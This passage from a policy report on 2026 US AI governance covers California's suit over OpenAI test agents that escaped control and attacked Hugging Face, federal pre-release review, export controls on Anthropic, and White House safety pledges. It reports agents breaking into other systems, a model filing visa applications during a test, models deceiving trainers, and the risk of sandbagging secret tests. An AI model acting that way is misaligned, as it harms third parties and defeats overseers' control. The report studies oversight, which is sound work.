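LASST also has to show that the attack injured LASST itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided the organisation did not spend the time preparing its own lawsuit. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and asks for no damages.

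California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the central accusation is close to the one SB 53 was written to support. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, did not follow its internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

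The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices in general, so the state can use it without proving that the attack was a critical safety incident. A breach of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice. The older law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but a court can also order a company to change its practices. For a developer of OpenAI's size, an order to stop certain tests until it improved its monitoring would probably cost much more than a $1 million penalty.

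California has also used subpoenas to try to find out what happened. It described OpenAI's answers as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

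These are all allegations, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. The company has acknowledged the attack, so the disputes are mainly about what it knew, what it promised and which laws apply.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap in SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought the request might partly serve to hinder competitors and reassure regulators after the attack. Both motives are plausible, but neither makes the proposal a bad one. A duty to monitor would apply to every covered developer, whatever its framework promised.

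### Do companies promise less once promises are enforceable?

SB 53 penalizes developers for violating their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't penalize them for making weak commitments. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of outside testing for every model and does five, while a competitor promises "appropriate" testing and does one. The first could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied, even though its model is less well tested. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. US agencies have a similar reason to keep their guidance vague, as the e-cigarette case illustrated.

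OpenAI loosened its framework before SB 53 became law, which complicates this theory. The December 2023 version allowed OpenAI to release only models that it scored as "medium" risk or below after safeguards. In April 2025, it replaced that score with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, explaining that other company policies would address it. OpenAI added that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

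This clause in OpenAI's framework is one of the marginal-risk clauses that the EU's AI Office later discouraged. OpenAI more likely added it because of competition than because of liability, since the clause is about competitors and no American law yet required the company to follow its framework. Legal advice may also have influenced the decision, because California's legislature was already considering SB 53.

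Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, it published a third version that added harmful manipulation as a risk and expanded its coverage of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them. The new version also extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company. Google attributed the changes to its research and to experience with earlier versions. That explanation is credible because researchers had recently shown in experiments that models sometimes deceive their trainers, and because a company trying to reduce its exposure would not have added promises it then had to keep.

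Developers can reach different conclusions from the same new knowledge about safety. Within a five-month period, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of severe risks and Google added manipulation, which largely overlaps with persuasion. Both companies had access to the same published research.

Anthropic's changes are the hardest to interpret. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53, and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law's requirements or differ from them. After the split, the attorney general could enforce the compliance framework. Violating the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic could use to set more ambitious goals, would not automatically break the law, although a misleading statement about it still could.

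In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped the commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also began publishing a safety roadmap, whose contents it called "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and promised regular reports on its models' risks.

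Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Kaplan, its chief science officer, also told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors continued. Only the point about tests reflects new knowledge about safety. The others concern politics and competition, and Anthropic did not list legal exposure among these reasons.

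The rewrite did lower that exposure, since a company cannot mislead people about a pause it no longer promises. But Anthropic had already separated the policy from its legal framework two months earlier, so it had less need to weaken the policy if liability was its main motive. The timing fits either explanation, and the published reasons cannot settle the question because a company that softened a promise on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to say so.

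OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity safeguards is just as ambiguous. It clearly helped the company's legal position, but it also has a technical rationale, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer opportunities for sabotage. The acknowledged ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI had always read the framework this way or adopted the reading when it needed to release the model.

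Developers that have signed the EU code can't freely weaken their frameworks, because they still have to meet the code's more detailed requirements. A vague framework for California would save them little work, though it would reduce what the state's attorney general could enforce.

Comparing promises by how easily outsiders can check them would provide better evidence. If legal exposure prompts revisions, companies should first soften deadlines, test durations and numerical limits, since a prosecutor can prove that a company missed them. If new knowledge prompts revisions, companies should mostly change the parts about risks and tests that researchers have recently learned more about. Developers with revenue below $500 million would be a useful comparison, because they also face competition but SB 53 does not require them to have a framework.

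## US government review of frontier models before release

California and New York can penalize developers that break their published promises. The federal government has no such law, but since June 2026 it has reviewed some of the most capable models before public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and officials keep the terms secret. The government has also used export law to make one developer withdraw two models, so other developers know they could face similar action if they refuse a review. This arrangement is the clearest AI example of informal enforcement, in which officials use requests, warnings or threats of other action without a formal proceeding.

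### Testing by agreement

Government testing of frontier models began as a voluntary arrangement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, test their major new models before and after release. The NIST unit responsible, then called the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not let the public see the testing. A company without an agreement could release its models as before.

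### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending government computer systems. Section 3 deals with new models, and gave federal agencies 60 days to create a set of tests and a voluntary framework for using them.

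The tests are classified and measure how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose them. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

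The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer wanted power companies to have its model on 1 October, it would give the government access from about 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long those companies can be the only users, so the public might not get the model until November or later.

Under section 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 to require a licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days.

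Soon after the signing, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become de facto standards, and that companies outside them may face informal pressure. The Commerce Department gave developers a reason to worry within ten days.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic had built two models with the same underlying capabilities. It offered Mythos 5 to selected organizations and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned off both models for everyone.

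Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive had passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a scramble of about 24 hours between that report and Lutnick's letter. Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no specifics about the security concern. It considered the weakness minor and common to other companies' models.

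Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter also received less scrutiny than an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that those departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

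The legal basis is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about "diversion", the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its code or weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

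On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the controls, arguing that they exceeded the government's statutory powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, in two stages.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick's explanation that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

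On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

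Anthropic also announced that it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The company had an unusually strong reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that it was preparing to go public and that the risk of another shutdown could have put off investors.

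### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. Before the release, it showed the government the models' capabilities. Officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" and wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

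The preview lasted nearly two weeks. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI's case is better evidence of informal enforcement than Anthropic's. Anthropic faced a formal legal requirement, however weak its basis, and risked penalties for export violations if it carried on. OpenAI received only a request, yet it delayed a major product until officials were satisfied.

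### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. At a White House briefing on 4 August, officials told representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several other companies that the framework would stay private.

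*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the briefing, that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". They wanted developers to submit models that were nearly ready for launch for up to 30 days, and several officials from different agencies would run the review. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. Because developers often use new models internally before releasing them, limiting access could affect how they work as well as what they sell.

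The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials have little influence over the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones, and nobody can recall a model from computers that already hold a copy. Some American open-weight developers did not welcome the exemption because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

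In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) found that the White House had not named any one department or official to deal with developers. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries shared the work, so a company that disagreed with one of them could not easily tell who had the final decision.

The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers who joined could still share models with foreign governments. By then the administration had signed a public accord with AI companies, which the next section covers.

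### Security measure or licensing system?

Officials present the June controls as a response to a specific danger. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that CAISI, rather than his bureau, is responsible for them. The administration also maintains that Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. The fear of diversion had some basis, because Mythos could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, which foreign intelligence services would value. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank strongly critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

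It objects to the system that resulted, arguing that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which amounts to licensing without any authority from Congress. It also warns that a president could use this power to favour political allies or punish critics. That warning is plausible, since a court later found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic in their separate dispute.

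Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Members of both parties questioned Kessler at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

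"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to the two companies in June and July, since neither could offer its best model to the general public until officials agreed. It is less clear that the term fits the whole industry, because a licensing authority normally covers everyone in a defined category, and these events involved two developers over about four weeks. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that major developers might decline to take part or that the criteria might cover too few models, neither of which would be a problem under a real licensing law.

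### Telling a request from a threat

A request becomes a threat when an official links refusal to a penalty. Kessler came close to doing so. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the executive order.

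His answer could still describe two different policies. Officials might restrict any model they find dangerous, whether or not its developer cooperated. That would be ordinary regulation with a voluntary early warning, and a developer that skipped the review would risk a late and disruptive restriction only if its model was dangerous. Alternatively, officials might restrict a model because its developer skipped the review, even if they have no evidence against the model, which would make the review compulsory.

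If a developer declined the review, released a capable model and the government took no action, that would show the review was voluntary in practice. Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise but does not settle the matter. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests presumably came before Lutnick's letter, since withdrawal was no longer voluntary after it. But officials also had Amazon's findings by then, so they may have acted because of the weakness Amazon found, because of Amodei's refusal, or both.

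Another sign is whether the penalty concerns the same subject as the request. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the regulator allegedly offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations. Export controls meant to keep hacking tools from foreign spies have a purpose much closer to that of a cybersecurity review. A threat to cancel a developer's government contracts would be harder to justify on that ground.

Published criteria would also help by letting a company check whether it was being treated the same as its competitors. OpenAI could not do this in June because the agencies had not finished the framework and the only precedent was Anthropic's.

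Without such evidence, a developer has to guess how likely a penalty is, and it may cooperate even if officials have made no threat and it thinks a penalty unlikely. Suppose a launch is worth $10 million a day. Waiting 12 days for clearance, as OpenAI did, would cost at most $120 million. If the developer launched anyway and officials blocked the model for 18 days, it would lose $180 million in sales and perhaps another $300 million from customers who lost trust in the service. Refusing to wait would make financial sense only if the chance of a block were below 25%.

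### Do threats suit a fast-changing industry?

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended regulation by threat in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argues that it works best when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, such as just after a new technology is invented. A formal rule made at that stage may last for decades despite resting on poor information. If the agency does nothing, the industry may settle into harmful habits. A warning lets the agency influence companies in the meantime, and the agency can withdraw it if it proves unnecessary.

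His examples include a 2004 speech in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers to let customers use whatever applications they chose. The commission then investigated a small telephone company, Madison River, for allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled within a month and paid $15,000.

Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, criticized such methods in a 1997 article on "administrative arm-twisting". Wu quotes Noah's view that they are an "intractable problem" because officials with such wide discretion are so hard to control. In *Governance by the Backdoor*, a later article about the FDA, Noah argues that an agency with powers over licences and enforcement can combine threats with offers to obtain "voluntary" compliance with almost anything it wants. Even when the agency could have imposed the same demand formally,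 the company loses the safeguards of a formal process.

The events of 2026 support Wu's argument about speed. Officials acted within about a day of learning of a possible danger, whereas Congress has debated AI laws for years without passing one on frontier models. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, doubted that agencies would readily retract threats, because they have reputations to protect. Officials reversed this decision in 18 days, which partly answers that doubt. But Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls, so Anthropic never regained the position it held before 12 June.

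Wu's argument fits other parts of the case badly. He assumes that a company can test a threat by ignoring it and seeing whether the agency acts. Anthropic could not safely do that, because Lutnick had imposed a requirement that took effect immediately. Wu also values threats because companies learn from them what behaviour the agency wants. By Anthropic's account, Lutnick did not explain in his first letter what the company had to fix. Other developers learned even less, since the government did not publish the letter and they had to rely on press reports.

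Wu considers some threats presumptively abusive, including those that agencies use to get around explicit limits set by Congress. Here Congress had not explicitly forbidden controls on remote access, though it may never have authorized them. Brito shows how much an agency can achieve in that position. Years after Madison River paid, a federal appeals court held that the commission had no power over a much larger provider, Comcast, in a similar dispute. Small companies may comply with demands that would fail in court, so courts may never rule on the agency's authority.

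Brito mainly objects that an agency can investigate before it threatens anyone, so it need not choose between a threat and doing nothing. CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic and could have examined the weakness first. If officials believed that foreign intelligence services might exploit it within hours, a few days of testing could have been too long. Even then, they could have told Anthropic exactly what worried them. Mayer Brown also points to a public alternative. Commerce could have used the temporary category for newly identified technologies on its export-control list to publish technical criteria for every developer.

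Noah's criticism best explains the settlement. Amazon had reported a weakness in two existing models, but Anthropic's commitments extended to its future ones. Officials used a short-term power over two products to gain lasting influence over the company's later releases, without a rule, a hearing or a published agreement. They could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic may not have given up much, though. The company already supported a legal power for the government to block unsafe models, provided that the process was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It may have agreed willingly to the testing but objected to how officials obtained it. Noah's concern would apply either way, because a developer with less sympathy for regulation would have faced the same choice with fewer lawyers and less money.

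Rasser wants to keep reviews fast but add safeguards. He proposes that Congress create a review agency with emergency powers, proportionate remedies and protection from industry and political influence. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which had not become law by early December 2026, would move oversight to a civilian agency.

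### What secrecy does to flexibility

Officials can revise an unpublished framework faster than any other text covered so far because they need no comment period, vote or public explanation. If attackers develop a new technique in March, the NSA could add it to its tests the same month. Keeping the tests secret also makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which capabilities worry the United States most.

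Few people can find mistakes in secret tests. Suppose the NSA has models attempt 20 practice break-ins and counts any model that succeeds at 12 as a covered frontier model. If half the exercises use software that companies no longer run, the tests could miss a model that is dangerous to modern networks. An academic specialist might notice this in an afternoon but will never see the exercises, and a developer that learns only its model's result may not notice either.

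The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already do classified work and take no money from the developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The outside checks would take extra time and money but would bring in independent knowledge without revealing the tests.

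The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. Officials could publish who makes each decision, how long it may take, what a trusted partner must do to qualify and how a developer can object. This would considerably help developers that were not at the August briefing, with almost no benefit to attackers. Semafor reports concern in the industry that these developers may stay out of the programme because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

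Secrecy also removes some pressure on officials to be consistent. Parrillo found that companies watch for exceptions and complain when a competitor gets one, which can make published guidance rigid. Officials applying a secret framework can treat each model on its merits, but they can also favour one company without the others knowing. If they change the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was new evidence, lobbying or a political dispute. Even if the framework is very flexible, it may incorporate little research from outside the government.

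## White House safety pledges of 2023 and 2026

Officials keep the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 secret, but the White House has also obtained two sets of public pledges from AI companies. Sixteen companies signed the first set between July 2023 and July 2024, and six signed the second in September 2026. Neither set carries a penalty for breaking it. The Biden administration never set up a way to check whether companies kept the first set, but the Trump administration has attached a task force and deadlines to the second.

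### The eight commitments of 2023

President Joe Biden's staff announced the first promises in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

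1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
7. research risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy
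8. support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

At first the promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader might never have had to act on them. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the promises could also apply to companies behind the leader.

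The signatories intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned part of the second commitment into a reporting duty. Trump later revoked the order, but nobody cancelled the promises, so they remained in place.

### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool, and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside evaluations, so each company largely controlled its own score by choosing what to publish.

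The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, and all of them had signed in the first round.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

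A company may score zero because it does nothing or because it publishes nothing. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish, and a company with excellent defences against theft has good reason not to describe them. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of how well companies guard their models. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges, because a company earned a point for publicly describing a practice even if its staff didn't follow it or it didn't work. OpenAI had the highest score, yet it lost control of agents during its own tests in 2026. None of the 30 indicators covered a company's ability to contain a model during testing.

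The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because OpenAI or Google might have tested their models just as much without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report about six months after signing, partly to explain what they did differently because of their promises. They also recommend promises precise enough to check and suited to each company's business.

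### The accord of 29 September 2026

By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll that month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump invited the companies' leaders to lunch at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. In December, the White House listed xAI as SpaceX.

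The accord is about a page long. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or otherwise entering systems in unintended ways
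2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

The 2023 commitments mostly covered what a company does with its models. The 2026 accord deals mainly with who checks the company's work, both inside and outside the company, as is common in banking and corporate accounting.

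| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies over a year | 6 companies in one day |
| Main subject | Testing, security and public information | Internal controls and audits |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Deadlines | None, though companies agreed to start at once | None at signing, five since December 2026 |
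| Penalty | None | None |
| Link to future law | Promises last until regulations cover the same issues | Signatories accept that laws may eventually follow |

The accord partly meets Wang and colleagues' recommendations. It is better tailored to its signatories, and an auditor can see confidential evidence that outside researchers cannot. But the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the public, so a repeat of the 2025 study might find even less public evidence to score.

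Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" and that their futures were at stake if something went wrong. House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing with him, described "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism.

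Developers could police each other to some extent, since a serious accident at one company may bring stricter rules for all. But one developer can't normally see another's internal tests. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the attack was discovered by Hugging Face itself, not by a competitor of OpenAI.

Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six signatories, and neither are Apple or any European or Chinese developer. It is unclear which of them the White House asked to sign. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models as well as their own, so businesses buy a large share of their AI through companies that have not promised to follow the accord.

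### A task force and five deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice-chairs are Scott Kupor, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

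The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that task force members asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

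Officials had already gone beyond the accord by then. The task force took its first action because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Its leaders then warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. None of the accord's four layers involves telling the government about an incident, so the warning added an expectation that the companies had not agreed to. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards, and that participants at the 15 October meeting did not discuss new laws.

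The warning specified no punishment. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models four months earlier, so a developer could reasonably take the warning seriously.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three commitments due by 31 December 2026: each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth commitment is weaker, saying only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

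Semafor still called the accord "nonbinding" but said the meeting added "heft", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The dates matter because they let outsiders check whether companies have met duties that were otherwise vague. In January, for example, a journalist could ask each company to name its auditor.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have not said when, or whether, they will publish the results. Each company writes the standards its auditor will apply, and it may hire the auditor a month before it has those standards. The signatories agreed in September to meet regularly to develop common standards, but they have set no date for completing them.

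Revision has been easy so far. Officials and companies added five deadlines about two months after the signing, without a public comment period or a vote. They could add a duty to contain models during testing just as quickly, or drop the audit deadline if companies found it inconvenient.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

To treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

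Google's 2011 settlement with the FTC shows how a voluntary commitment can become binding. Under the voluntary US–EU Safe Harbor programme, companies could move personal data out of Europe if they certified to the Commerce Department that they followed certain privacy principles. Google joined, then used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz. The FTC alleged that Google had broken its own privacy policy and had falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor principles. Google paid nothing at that stage, but accepted an order requiring independent privacy audits for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million over claims that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.

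The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company risks penalties if it violates that order. A first case over a safety pledge would therefore probably lead to supervision rather than a large payment, though years of compulsory audits might achieve much of the accord's purpose.

A promise to a president is harder to enforce than Google's promise to follow the Safe Harbor. Officials designed the Safe Harbor with FTC enforcement in mind, and companies had to declare publicly that they followed it. The accord has no such arrangement. If a company makes a promise only to officials, it can hardly have misled customers. Trump published the accord and the executives spoke to reporters, which helps the FTC, but the agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing an AI product. The case would be much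 easier if a company repeated the promise in its marketing. For example, the FTC would have a straightforward claim if a developer told hospitals on its website that an independent auditor checked its controls, but had never hired one.

The wording of a pledge also affects how easily the FTC can enforce it. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company lacked "robust internal controls", because the signatories did not define the phrase, but it could easily prove that a company had failed to hire an auditor by 31 December. The December deadlines therefore made the accord easier to enforce, even though they gave the FTC no new power. The promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting is still a poor basis for a case, because a company can say it tried.

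Politics may also discourage the FTC from suing. When Trump named agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball noted. Ferguson's seat on the task force puts him in a good position to know what the companies promised, but he would be suing over an agreement that Trump presents as a success and whose deadlines Ferguson may have helped negotiate.

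### Investors and auditors

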